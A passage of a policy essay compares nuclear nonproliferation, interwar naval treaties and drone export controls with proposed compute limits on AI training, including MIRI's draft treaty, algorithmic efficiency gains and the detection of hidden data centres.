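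But the same six cases would appear if those 14 countries had never wanted a bomb. Sanctions would then have stopped one programme out of six, and 17 per cent would be the correct success rate. The record of sanctions can't show whether the 14 countries ever wanted a bomb.

Miller therefore needs other evidence. If he is right, countries should have started fewer programmes after Congress made the threat of sanctions credible in the late 1970s, and the fall should be concentrated among those that depended on the United States. He finds support in worldwide data from 1950 to 2000 and in the histories of South Korea and Taiwan, which both relied heavily on American protection and gave up weapons programmes. In a roundtable on his later book by the scholarly forum ISSF, reviewers found his case for sanctions since the mid-1970s convincing.

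This kind of deterrent depends on how the United States treats other countries. Its leniency towards Pakistan after 1979 presumably made the threat less believable to any government that thought Washington might one day need it too. Miller (2019) adds that sanctions relief should be prompt and meaningful once a country agrees to a deal. A government that expects to stay under sanctions whatever it does has little reason to stop.

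Access to legal nuclear technology can strengthen the threat of sanctions. Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, finds that countries with nuclear power programmes are no more likely to seek or acquire weapons than countries without them. A power programme brings in monitors who may detect weapons work, and it gives the country more to lose from sanctions.

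### Separating the causes

The timing doesn't show which cause mattered most. The NPT took effect in 1970, the suppliers organised after 1974, and the threat of sanctions became credible a few years later. It is more useful to ask which countries each cause should have held back.

| Cause | Countries it should restrain most | Evidence for it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply controls | Those with weak industry or badly run projects | Libya's failure; slower projects since 1970 | Many countries built centrifuges alone |
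| Threat of sanctions | Those that depend on the United States | Fewer new programmes among them since the late 1970s | Many also had American protection |
| Security guarantees | Allies with dangerous neighbours | South Korea gave up its programme | The same allies were exposed to sanctions |
| Weak demand | Those with no serious enemy | Italy and Sweden stopped short of a bomb | Nobody can observe what a government would have wanted |

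The effects of security guarantees and sanctions are the hardest to tell apart, because an ally that builds a bomb risks losing both protection and trade, and its leaders may not distinguish between the two.

Some argue that demand for nuclear weapons is weak because they are useless for most military purposes and make their owners look dangerous. Hymans observes that the Indian, Pakistani and North Korean tests did not set off a rush to copy them. By 2013 fewer states were engaged in suspicious nuclear work than ever before. Kemp thinks many countries are satisfied with being able to build a bomb if they need one. He warned in 2014 that events like those in Ukraine could change their minds, and that "Half-century-old technology controls cannot possibly hold up forever."

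The description of a limit that was sometimes evaded but still restrained proliferation therefore fits the whole system of treaty, inspections, sanctions and alliances better than the suppliers' rules. The rules probably delayed poorly run programmes by several years, but they were never the only obstacle and may not have been the main one for a competent state.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

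Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have both pointed to the IAEA as a model for governing AI. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn reject the comparison in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025). They describe the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something others cannot get without them. In their view, enriched uranium and plutonium meet this condition, but nothing in AI does. Chips come closest, but smugglers have moved large numbers of them to China.

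Kemp thinks nearly any country could enrich its own uranium, and his evidence weakens the nuclear half of this argument. Far fewer countries could make advanced AI chips. TSMC makes most of them, using machines that only one Dutch company sells. Horowitz and Kahn reply that this concentration is temporary and that Chinese companies could catch up. For now, AI chips may be easier to restrict than basic centrifuges.

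Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, accept that both technologies need physical inputs but think nuclear transfers are much easier to notice. They have a point about reactors, but Khan sold centrifuge parts for more than a decade before anyone stopped him. A data centre with 100,000 chips is probably easier to find than a small centrifuge plant because it uses so much power.

Nuclear controls have never had to deal with a finished product that can be downloaded. Khan gave Libya a detailed weapon design, but it was of little use without the material to build the weapon. Someone who downloads an open-weight model has the capability itself and needs only enough computing power to run it.

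Nuclear technology also has a clearer line between civilian and military use, although the two overlap. Some countries extract plutonium to make reactor fuel, and the centrifuges that enrich fuel for power stations can also make bomb material, so Klyman and Piliero go too far when they say that enriching uranium to bomb grade and extracting plutonium have no peaceful purpose. Still, an inspector can measure how enriched the uranium is. No such measurement separates a model that helps chemists design drugs from one that could help a terrorist make a nerve agent.

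Fewer people want nuclear technology than want AI. Hymans lists only 17 dedicated nuclear weapons projects in almost seventy years, while companies produced 51 notable AI models in 2023 alone. Nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, so most countries lose little by not enriching uranium. A country that gave up advanced AI would lose a technology with uses in almost every industry. If weak demand is a large part of why nuclear controls have worked, a limit on AI would have to work without that advantage.

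Horowitz and Kahn add that even a crude, old bomb transforms a country's position, whereas AI becomes more valuable as it improves. A limit that keeps a rival only a year behind is therefore still useful, because the rival has a weaker system, but partial evasion is worthwhile too. A company that smuggles in half the chips it wants can still use them, whereas Libya got nothing from half a centrifuge plant. Horowitz and Kahn concede that superintelligence might give its first owner a lasting advantage, in which case even one successful evader could defeat the limit.

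Miller's argument applies best to countries that rely on American chips, such as the United Arab Emirates, which accepted Washington's conditions for its AI campus. Other governments that rely on these chips may quietly drop plans that Washington would punish, and those decisions would not appear in any list of smuggling cases. China depends less on the United States and has more reason to resist. If most of the visible evasion involves China, it is a poor guide to how the threat of losing American technology affects other countries.

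## Treaty limits on warships and export limits on armed drones

Between the world wars, the main naval powers limited their battleships by treaty, and competition moved to other classes of ship. Since 1987 the United States has restricted exports of large drones, and some of the countries it refused have bought from China or Türkiye instead.

### The Washington Treaty of 1922

The United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Treaty in February 1922 to reduce the danger and cost of competing in warships. They abandoned their battleship programmes and, with a few named exceptions, agreed to start no new battleships for ten years (*Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, Papers Relating to the Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922). The treaty limited new battleships to 35,000 tons and their guns to 16 inches in calibre, and it capped each fleet's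 total tonnage.

The treaty limited each smaller warship to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but did not limit how many a navy could build. The United States had tried and failed to extend the battleship ratio to other classes, according to Weapons and Warfare.

| Power | Battleships, 1922 cap (tons) | Aircraft carriers, 1922 cap (tons) | Heavy cruisers, 1930 cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 | 18 ships, 180,000 tons |
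| British Empire | 525,000 | 135,000 | 15 ships, 146,800 tons |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 | 12 ships, 108,400 tons |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 | None |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 | None |

### Cruisers and carriers

The maximum size for a cruiser soon became the normal size, because a navy that built smaller ones risked having to fight a rival's larger ones. By 1930 the United States planned to have fifteen heavy cruisers of 10,000 tons each, the maximum. Britain wanted seventy cruisers to police its empire but could not afford that many at the maximum size, so it argued for lower limits at conferences in Geneva in 1927 and London in 1930. Pen & Sword Books, which publishes a history of the warships built under the treaty, says the treaty also influenced the design of very large destroyers and submarines.

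Navies shifted some of their effort from battleships to aircraft carriers. Each power could convert two ships that it would otherwise have had to scrap into carriers of up to 33,000 tons. The United States and Japan both did so, and Japan's two conversions, the Akagi and the Kaga, took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor. The treaty also defined carriers as ships above 10,000 tons, so a navy could build smaller ones without counting them towards its total. Japan began one, the Ryujo, in 1929.

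### The London Treaty of 1930

The five powers met again in London and closed several of these gaps. The *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, reproduced by NavWeaps, redefined aircraft carriers to include ships of any size and extended the pause in battleship building to the end of 1936. The United States, Britain and Japan also agreed to dispose of nine more battleships and to cap their cruisers, destroyers and submarines.

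France and Italy did not accept the caps on smaller ships, so the other three powers included a clause that let each of them exceed its caps if shipbuilding by an outside power threatened its security. The clause made the treaty easier to sign, but it also meant that shipbuilding by one country outside the caps could loosen them for all three.

The new rules also had gaps. They divided cruisers into heavy and light by gun size, so a "light" cruiser could still weigh 10,000 tons. Japan's Mogami-class cruisers each carried fifteen 6.1-inch guns, the largest size allowed on a light cruiser, and Japan replaced them with 8-inch guns after the treaty expired. The treaty also exempted surface warships of 600 tons or less. Japan designed torpedo boats to fit the exemption and armed them so heavily that one, the Tomozuru, capsized in 1934.

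These ships avoided the limits legally, but some states also evaded them by understating tonnage. The treaties required governments to tell each other the size of every new ship but provided no inspectors to check. Italy's four Zara-class cruisers were officially 10,000 tons but actually exceeded 11,000, and several Japanese cruisers were also over the limit. Some of the excess may have come from poor weight control during construction, though the governments did not admit to it afterwards. The extra tonnage made a cruiser only about a tenth larger, and navies gained much more from being legally free to build more cruisers.

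### Germany's pocket battleships

Germany had not signed the Washington Treaty. The Treaty of Versailles, which the victors imposed on it in 1919, limited its new heavy warships to 10,000 tons, far too small for a normal battleship, but did not restrict the size of their guns. From 1929 Germany built three ships with six 11-inch guns each, which the British press called pocket battleships. They could outgun any cruiser built to the Washington limits and outrun most battleships.

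The Washington Treaty classed any ship with a gun above 8 inches as a battleship, whatever it weighed. The Washington powers had limited both size and guns, but Versailles limited only the size of Germany's ships, so Germany could put larger guns on smaller ships. Germany also broke the Versailles limit itself, since all three ships exceeded 10,000 tons. France responded by building the Dunkerque, a fast battleship of about 26,500 tons, within its Washington allowance. The three German ships, though a small breach of naval disarmament, helped restart battleship construction elsewhere.

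### What the naval limits achieved

The Washington Treaty required the five powers to scrap more than 1.6 million tons of old and new battleships, according to *Washington Naval Treaty of 1922*, a presentation by the naval war game publisher Admiralty Trilogy. They kept about 1.8 million tons. The treaty reduced real naval strength by less than the scrapped tonnage, because navies would soon have retired some of the old ships anyway and might never have finished some of the new ones. The amount of money saved is uncertain because it depends on which ships the governments would otherwise have paid for.

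The London Treaty allowed the United States, Britain and Japan a total of 435,200 tons of heavy cruisers, or 27 per cent of the battleship tonnage scrapped. If all of those cruisers had existed only because of the Washington Treaty, the displaced share would be 0.27, and a ton of cruiser would have to be almost four times as dangerous as a ton of battleship for the treaty to do harm. It was probably less dangerous, because a shell's weight grows roughly with the cube of its calibre, so an 8-inch shell weighs about an eighth as much as a 16-inch one.

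Carriers are a better argument against the treaty, because they turned out to be more dangerous than battleships. Adding the five powers' whole carrier allowance of 471,000 tons raises the displaced share to 0.57 and lowers the break-even to about 1.8. But that share is a very high estimate, since navies were already experimenting with carriers in 1921 and would have built many without a treaty. It also assumes the navies used their whole allowance.

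The battleship limits therefore probably reduced naval armament overall for about fifteen years. They ended because Japan withdrew, giving the required two years' notice in December 1934. In 1937 it began building the Yamato, a battleship nearly twice the size the treaty had allowed. The London Treaty had also let Japan keep an older battleship, the Hiei, for training, with some of its guns and armour removed. Japan later restored the ship to full strength.

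### Why large drones counted as missiles

The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) is a voluntary arrangement to stop the spread of missiles that could deliver nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. The United States and six other countries set it up in 1987, and it now has 35 members. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025) explains that the strictest rules apply to Category I systems, which can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. Members should presume that they will refuse to export these systems, and should approve sales only rarely. They have more freedom to export Category II systems, which include drones that can fly as far but carry less.

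The regime covers unmanned aircraft as well as missiles. In 1987 most drones were targets for testing weapons or flew short surveillance missions, so they seemed to have more in common with missiles than with aeroplanes. But the same threshold later applied to the MQ-9 Reaper, an American drone that flies for many hours, fires guided weapons and returns to base. Piloted aircraft are exempt, so the United States could sell an F-16 fighter, which carries a much heavier load, without the regime's presumption of refusal.

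### Refused buyers and Chinese sales

The United States exported Category I drones only to France, Italy, Germany and the United Kingdom, according to the Congressional Research Service. *U.S. Aims to Expand Drone Sales* (Kimball, 2020) reports that countries in the Middle East and Southeast Asia wanted American drones but could not get them.

Chinese manufacturers supplied some of them. The University of Pennsylvania's *Combat Drones Made in China Are Coming to a Conflict Near You* cites figures from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) showing that China delivered 220 drones to 16 countries over about a decade. The United Arab Emirates, Egypt and Saudi-led forces used the Chinese drones.

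China is not a member of the MTCR but made an unenforceable pledge in 1992 to follow its guidelines. It says its export models fall just below the Category I line, which would make them substitutes designed to fit the limit, much like the A800 chip that Nvidia designed to fit the 2022 export rule. But the Congressional Research Service cites press and expert reports that China has also exported Category I drones, which would mean it ignored its pledge.

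### The study of who acquired armed drones

In *Who's prone to drone?*, Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann (2022) assembled worldwide data on which countries pursued and obtained armed drones between 1994 and 2019. They tested the effects of type of government, the desire for status, and security threats such as terrorism. Type of government made no significant difference from 1994 to 2010, but from 2011 to 2019 non-democracies were significantly more likely to pursue and obtain armed drones. Horowitz and colleagues attribute the change to China's entry into the export market, which made armed drones easier to get, mainly for non-democracies.

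*China Has Made Drone Warfare Global*, a 2020 article by the three political scientists that Al Majalla reprinted, gives the underlying counts. Only the United States, Britain and Israel had armed drones before 2011. Another 18 countries obtained them by the end of 2019, and 11 of those bought from China. Nine of the 11 were non-democracies when they first acquired the drones. Over the same years, the United States exported armed drones only to France. Non-democracies were more than eight times as likely as democracies to acquire armed drones.

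Comparing the two periods helps rule out some other explanations. If drones had spread after 2010 only because the technology was getting cheaper, democracies should have benefited too. The pattern fits the arrival of a new seller that attached few conditions to its sales. But the evidence comes from only 18 countries, and several non-democracies faced uprisings or civil wars after 2011, which statistical measures of security threats may not fully capture.

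The comparison also can't show the effect of the US limit, because US policy was strict in both periods. The change between them is evidence about the effect of China's entry into the market. Measuring the effect of US restraint would require knowing what the 11 buyers would have done if the United States had been willing to sell.

### Whether US restraint caused the Chinese sales

The United Arab Emirates offers the strongest evidence for a causal link. It had long wanted American drones, according to Israel Hayom (2020), and could easily pay for them. Fiala, in *China's Drone Diplomacy*, calls China a "supplier of last resort", which suggests that many of its customers had tried elsewhere first. But Fiala also traces the exports to China's defence-industrial strategy, which emphasised unmanned systems, so China would probably have had drones to sell whatever the United States did.

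American drones are also too expensive for many of China's customers. The US government later approved a sale to Qatar of eight aircraft with weapons and equipment for $1.96 billion, or $245 million each, according to Breaking Defense's *US greenlights potential $1.96 billion MQ-9B drone deal for Qatar*. And a 2015 US policy required buyers to obey human rights law and not to use drones unlawfully against their own people. Even if the MTCR had never covered drones, several of China's customers might have failed to meet those conditions or refused to accept them.

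US restraint therefore probably cost American companies some sales to rich Gulf states, but had less effect on whether poorer countries armed themselves. It also left some friendly countries without large drones, including Eastern European countries that had struggled to buy them, according to Reuters (2025).

Where a buyer switched to Chinese drones, the risk of misuse probably rose. The United States can withhold spare parts and ammunition from a customer that breaks its rules, while China asks much less of its buyers. At one point even France needed American permission to deploy armed Reapers. But the regime was meant to prevent the delivery of weapons of mass destruction, and the Congressional Research Service says it is unclear whether any country has sought drones in order to build cruise missiles. Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official, warned that relaxing the rule for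 drones could make it easier to relax the one for ballistic missiles later.

### After the United States relaxed its policy

In July 2020 the Trump administration decided to treat large drones that fly slower than 800 kilometres an hour as Category II, and the Biden administration kept this policy. In September 2025 the State Department went further and began to review drone exports the same way it reviews fighter jet sales. An unnamed official said the aim was to make the United States the leading supplier "instead of ceding that space to Turkey and China", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales*.

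The first deals after the 2020 change were four drones for Taiwan, worth $600 million, and a $2.9 billion sale to the United Arab Emirates. The Emirati sale stalled, so the missile regime was evidently not the only obstacle. Breaking Defense later described the Qatari sale as potentially the first sale of MQ-9s to the Middle East.

Meanwhile, Türkiye took over much of the market. CNAS counted 69 sales of armed drones by Türkiye, China and the United States since 2018, according to *How Türkiye beat China and the US to become a drone leader*, from the Turkish state broadcaster TRT World. Türkiye made 65 per cent of the sales, China 26 per cent and the United States 8 per cent. TRT's *Türkiye leads global drone exports, surpassing US and China* adds that Chinese sales peaked in 2014, six years before the first US change, so American competition can't have started their decline.

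More recent SIPRI data show the same pattern. Shafaq News' *US and Iran account for 86% of military drone exports* reports that Türkiye supplied 281 of the 486 larger, reusable drones exported worldwide between 2022 and 2025. China exported only 64 military drones of all kinds. The United States exported 7,593, but 95 per cent went to Ukraine, all of them single-use weapons. The US total therefore reflects wartime aid and is weak evidence about the effect of the policy change.

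Türkiye's best-known drone, the Bayraktar TB2, carries only about 150 kilograms of weapons. Murat Aslan, a Turkish political scientist, tells TRT World that Türkiye developed its own drones because the United States and Israel had restricted or refused sales. His account is plausible, though it is also the official national story. Two decades of state investment also mattered, according to The Straits Times' *Turkey targets more defence sales as West rearms, alliances shift*. According to Freedom Bunker's *These Are The World’s Biggest Military Drone Exporters* (2026), Iran built up its drone industry in response to a UN arms embargo and exported 6,800 drones between 2022 and 2025, nearly all to Russia. Restrictions on what the two countries could buy may have helped turn them into drone exporters.

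### When displacement was large

| Limit | Outside supplier | Close substitute | What the rule measured | Displacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Treaty, battleships | None of importance | Cruisers only in part; carriers later | Fleet tonnage, ship size and guns | Moderate |
| Versailles, German warships | Not needed | The pocket battleship, for raiding | Ship size, but not guns | Three ships |
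| MTCR, large drones | China, later Iran | Smaller drones with guided weapons | Payload combined with range | Large |

What mattered most was whether any supplier remained outside the agreement. The Washington signatories included the countries that built nearly all the world's battleships, and they agreed not to build oversized ones for other countries or transfer their own warships to foreign navies. The nuclear suppliers' agreement came close to covering every supplier, apart from Khan's network. The MTCR never had that coverage for drones, because China could make them and had only promised to follow the guidelines without joining.

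An outside supplier matters less if its product is a poor substitute. A cruiser could not fight battleships, which was a battleship's main job. But many countries wanted drones to attack insurgents or lightly defended troops, and a small drone with a guided missile could do that almost as well as a Reaper. The regime set the 500-kilogram line because of its concern with weapons of mass destruction, so the line had little to do with a drone's usefulness in such attacks.

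When a rule limits only one feature, designers have a reason to improve the others, as Germany did with its guns. Governments can correct this by widening the rule, and the naval powers took only eight years to extend their caps from battleships and carriers to cruisers, destroyers and submarines. Widening the rule would not have worked for drones. If the MTCR had lowered its payload limit to cover the TB2, it could have restrained Türkiye, a member, but buyers could still have gone to China.

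## Limits on training compute, in force and proposed

Most rules on AI development are based on training compute, which is a rough guide to what a model can do, just as the tonnage used in the naval treaties was a poor guide to how well a ship could fight. Current laws impose requirements on models trained with more than a certain amount of compute but let anyone train them. Several proposals would forbid training above a stated amount of compute, which would make them capability limits in the full sense.

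### Thresholds that trigger duties

Under the European Union's AI Act, a model that took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train counts as posing systemic risk unless its developer shows otherwise. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. A California law signed in September 2025 sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, as does New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027. Both state laws mainly require large developers to publish how they manage severe risks and to report safety incidents.

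These laws don't stop a developer from closing a capability gap, so the only reason to stay below a threshold is to avoid the cost of complying with the duties. For a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run, that cost is probably too small to justify a weaker model. The cost could matter more to a smaller company just below a threshold.

Public figures can't show whether any developer has limited training compute to stay under a legal threshold. Some strong models are below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which each took less than half that much. But small models are also cheaper to train and run, and OpenAI has to meet the EU's duties for its larger models anyway. GPT-5, at an estimated 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, was below California's threshold, but OpenAI released it before the governor signed the law. Better evidence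 would be a company document that gives the threshold as the reason, or an unusual number of models just under a threshold, though outside estimates of training compute are mostly too rough to reveal such a cluster.

The proposed bans vary widely. Koopmanschap and Barten list four, from PauseAI, Anthony Aguirre, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, and a plan called *A Narrow Path*.

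| Law or proposal | Duties, monitoring or licence above (FLOP) | Ban above (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | None |
| California and New York | 10²⁶ | None |
| MIRI's draft treaty | 10²² | 10²⁴ |
| PauseAI, *Building the Pause Button* | None stated | 10²⁵ |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10²⁵ | 10²⁷ |
| Aguirre | 10²⁵ | 10²⁷ |

The compute threshold in the strictest proposed ban is a thousand times lower than in the loosest. All four proposals are meant to prevent much the same thing, so the thresholds differ mostly because little is known about how much compute it takes to train a dangerous model.

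### When the number stops tracking the danger

A rule that counts FLOP relies on a proxy. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, a paper from the Institute for Law and AI, describes what happens when a proxy in a legal rule fails to serve the rule's purpose. Such a rule can be under-inclusive, failing to cover things it should, or over-inclusive, covering things it shouldn't.

The paper's clearest example of an under-inclusive rule is the US Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which added a royalty to the price of digital recorders. Congress expected people to copy music onto digital tape, but they turned out to prefer MP3 files. The Act's definition of a digital recording left out anything stored on a computer's hard drive. When record companies sued the maker of the Rio, an early MP3 player, the court held that the Act did not cover a device that copied only from hard drives, and acknowledged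 that this left the Act with little effect.

Arms control has the same problem. In 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to place nuclear weapons in orbit. The Soviet Union then deployed a missile system that flew part of the way round the earth and came down before completing an orbit. In 1979 the two sides finally agreed on wording that covered it.

A given amount of training compute no longer indicates the same level of capability. GPT-4 is above the EU's threshold, while DeepSeek-V3.2, which scores much higher on Epoch AI's index, is below it. The European Commission can partly correct for this by changing the threshold or by designating models below it that are as capable as those above it. The rule can also cover models that aren't dangerous, since a huge model that only forecasts the weather would take as much compute as a dangerous one.

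Training compute is a flawed proxy for capability, but it may still be worth using. The institute's paper borrows an example from the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer, who compares a speed limit of 55 miles per hour with an instruction to drive safely. Some driving below 55 is dangerous and some above it is safe, but drivers and police know exactly which speeds are legal. A developer can also calculate a model's training compute before training it, but not its capability.

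### MIRI's draft treaty

Developers can avoid a national threshold by training in another country. *What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?*, another paper on the institute's site, lists this kind of move as one of four reasons for governments to set rules together. It finds a strong case for international oversight of companies that provide computing power, and a weaker or mixed case for international rules on who gets chips.

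The most detailed proposal for a worldwide limit, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), covers both. It is a full draft treaty with a commentary on each article. Scher, Abecassis and their colleagues work at MIRI, which believes that superintelligence built with today's methods would probably lead to human extinction. They acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty does not exist, and offer their numbers as best guesses.

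The draft treaty bars anyone from using more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train a new model, or more than 10²³ FLOP to further train a model that existed before the treaty. A training run above 10²² FLOP needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre, and may use only training methods on an approved list. Smaller runs need no permission. An international technical body could allow larger runs for purposes such as medicine and self-driving cars.

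The ban would start at a third of the compute DeepSeek used to train its V3 model in 2024. By mid-2025, developers had trained 50 to 100 models above that threshold. The ban would let people keep using those models, because Scher and colleagues expected many of them to be openly released by then and saw no feasible way to stop people from running them. They set the threshold low to leave a margin for error and for better methods.

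Inspectors can't count FLOP on a computer they don't know about, so the draft also limits where chips may be kept. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to house them in a declared and monitored facility. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely. Sixteen H100s running at half their peak speed would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, so a person with a legal private cluster could hardly break the ban alone. A hundred such clusters working together could reach 10²⁴ in a week if the connections between them caused no delay. The draft therefore forbids owners from linking small clusters, and limits each cluster's memory as well as its speed.

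The treaty would give governments 120 days to find and consolidate these clusters, which looks unrealistic for the small ones. According to the draft's appendix, authorities would register sites with more than 10,000 H100s on the first day and those with about 1,000 by the tenth, but would need until the second year to register clusters of 16. Most computing power is in large sites, so governments would control most of it long before they controlled most of the clusters.

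Once the chips are in known places, inspectors would check what they are doing. They could use cameras, measure power and network traffic, or rerun a declared computation to see whether it gives the declared result. Training needs far more communication between chips than answering users does, so slow cables could make a data centre nearly useless for training while still letting it answer users. If inspectors could not be sure what a facility was doing, its owner would have to switch the chips off. Inspectors would also monitor new chips from the factory onwards, and any factory they couldn't monitor would have to stop making chips.

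### Efficiency gains and the ban on research

A limit on compute loses force as training methods improve. Suppose that a dangerous capability needs R times the permitted compute today, and that better methods divide the compute needed for any given capability by g each year. The capability comes within the limit after

t = log R ÷ log g

years. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates of g that range from 3 to 60. The table also uses 6 as an invented middle value.

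| Compute needed today, as a multiple of the limit | g = 3 | g = 6 | g = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 years | 1.3 years | 0.6 years |
| 100 | 4.2 years | 2.6 years | 1.1 years |
| 1,000 | 6.3 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |

Lowering the limit tenfold adds the same delay whatever the starting point, about two years at the slowest rate of progress and under seven months at the fastest. The thousandfold difference between the proposed bans therefore adds at most about six years. Training GPT-5 took an estimated 66 times the compute the draft allows, so a model trained within the limit could match it in a little under four years at the slowest rate.

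Algorithmic progress is also uneven. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. That is almost two years of ordinary progress from one invention, and regulators would have little warning of another like it. Researchers might also find an approach that needs far less compute than deep learning, which would make a limit on chips hardly matter.

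Scher and colleagues call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea", but conclude that the treaty would fail without it. Their draft restricts work on better training methods for general-purpose models, on training across scattered sites, and on making or designing better AI chips. More efficient chips would make a data centre easier to hide by reducing its electricity use. An international office would sort restricted work into research that governments must monitor and research they must forbid. Funding, teaching or publishing forbidden research would also be illegal. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, would remain legal.

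The benefit depends on how much the restrictions would slow efficiency gains, which is hard to predict. If they cut the gains from a factor of 3 a year to a factor of 1.5, a hundredfold margin would last 11.4 years instead of 4.2. The restrictions might achieve this by deterring most researchers, who want to keep their jobs and publish openly. Nobody knows how much a small secret group could do without the thousands of outside papers such groups now build on.

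The drawbacks would be large. Scher and colleagues estimate that leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff and that major AI conferences draw about 70,000 people. Governments would monitor many of these researchers' employment and interview some of them about their work. They would find it hard to distinguish a better drug-discovery model from a better general method, because one often leads to the other. People who run permitted models would also go without cheaper and more efficient chips.

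In the United States, the restrictions would meet constitutional objections. Since 1946, American law has treated information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone creates it, even a private citizen. In 1979 the government tried to use this rule to stop The Progressive magazine from printing an account of how a hydrogen bomb works, but it dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide whether the rule violates free speech. AI research is far more widespread and commercially useful than bomb design, so a ban on publishing it would invite a stronger challenge.

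### Finding hidden data centres

Efficiency gains also make cheating harder to detect, because a smaller site can train the same model. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect the search for hidden chips to fail before other parts of enforcement. If governments track new chips, they need to search for hidden ones only once, when a treaty begins, but more than 20 million frontier AI chips would already exist by then.

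Besides the chips it traced to an owner, Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million to China without naming owners, and another 3.36 million to a mix of small known companies and unknown buyers. Its catalogue of data centres, which covers only large ones, shows where 15 per cent of all the chips are. Sales records and company interviews would presumably reveal the location of many more. Smuggled chips are the hardest to trace because their paperwork is false.

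Satellites can find the largest sites without the owner's cooperation. A data centre with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers that look out of place on such a small building. One with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a shipping container.

| H100s in a hidden site | Power | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | FLOP in a year | Outward signs |
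|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 3 hours | 3 × 10²⁷ | Large buildings and power lines |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 1.2 days | 3 × 10²⁶ | Unusual cooling equipment |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 12 days | 3 × 10²⁵ | Ordinary commercial cooling |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 117 days | 3 × 10²⁴ | Almost none |

The times come from the draft treaty and are based on chips running at half their peak speed, which is optimistic. Satellites alone could not enforce the ban even today, because a site with 1,000 H100s could break it in under two weeks without looking unusual from above. In a year, that site could use more compute than GPT-4's training took, and a site with 10,000 H100s could use nearly five times the estimated total for GPT-5.

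The 10-megawatt figure rests on one open study by Joshua Clymer, who built software to recognise data centres in satellite images. The software found every site above 10 megawatts in his sample and missed all four below. Four sites is a very small sample, and intelligence agencies probably have better images and other methods. But Clymer was not using the software to look for disguised sites. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could fully rule out a hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s if it were actively concealed.

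If training a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips today, a hundredfold gain in efficiency would cut that to 1,000. The training could then move from a site that is hard to hide to one that satellites would probably miss. By the earlier formula, a gain that large would take about one to four years. This is a second reason for the draft to restrict research.

### Secret projects and countries outside the treaty

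A government could join the treaty and run a secret project. The draft relies on spies and whistleblowers to discover such projects, and promises informants and their families protection and asylum. A large project would need many chips and a large staff of technicians and AI researchers, some of whom might share the fear that led to the treaty and report the project. The draft also gives the United States and China everything the technical body learns, so that each can check for itself.

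If one government suspects another, it can request an inspection, and the suspected country must open the site within 24 hours. But the treaty's Executive Council has to agree unanimously to the inspection, and its first two members are the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection on its own territory. A veto would look suspicious, but the two countries with the most capable AI developers would still be the hardest to inspect against their will.

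Drones spread despite the controls because China could supply the buyers that America refused. The draft would include China from the start, and Scher and colleagues expect the two powers to bring in nearly every other country. They estimate that if America paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China paused, they estimate that someone else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years.

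A country that stayed out would find it very hard to buy AI chips or the machines that make them. Members would also need authorisation to sell it many ordinary processors, since the rule covers all chips made with 28-nanometre or more advanced technology. The country could still rent computing power in members' monitored data centres. These terms would give governments strong reasons to join, but would also hurt consumers and industries in countries with no interest in superintelligence.

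If a country tried to build superintelligence anyway, members could impose sanctions, sabotage its computers or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. Members would promise not to treat such an attack as aggression, but that promise would not bind countries outside the treaty, and a nuclear-armed one might retaliate. The draft also presumes that anyone who exceeds the limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. This makes violations harder to excuse, but a dispute over how to count FLOP could become grounds for an attack.

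A country that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its covered chips and chipmaking machines. Scher and colleagues point out that North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built a bomb despite sanctions, and mention remote kill switches as a stronger safeguard. But such switches would also let each power cripple the other's data centres in a crisis.

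### How governments could lose the option

The draft assumes that governments can still choose restraint later. Barnett, who also works at MIRI, examines what would remove that option and sorts 15 developments by how hard they would be to reverse.

| Reversibility, in Barnett's judgement | Examples |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | Better training methods; a new approach to AI; the creation or release of a catastrophically dangerous model |
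| Difficult | Chips in too many places to track; training across scattered sites; a society that depends on advancing AI |
| Reversible | Ways to fool monitoring equipment; lobbying by AI companies; governments' refusal to accept inspections |

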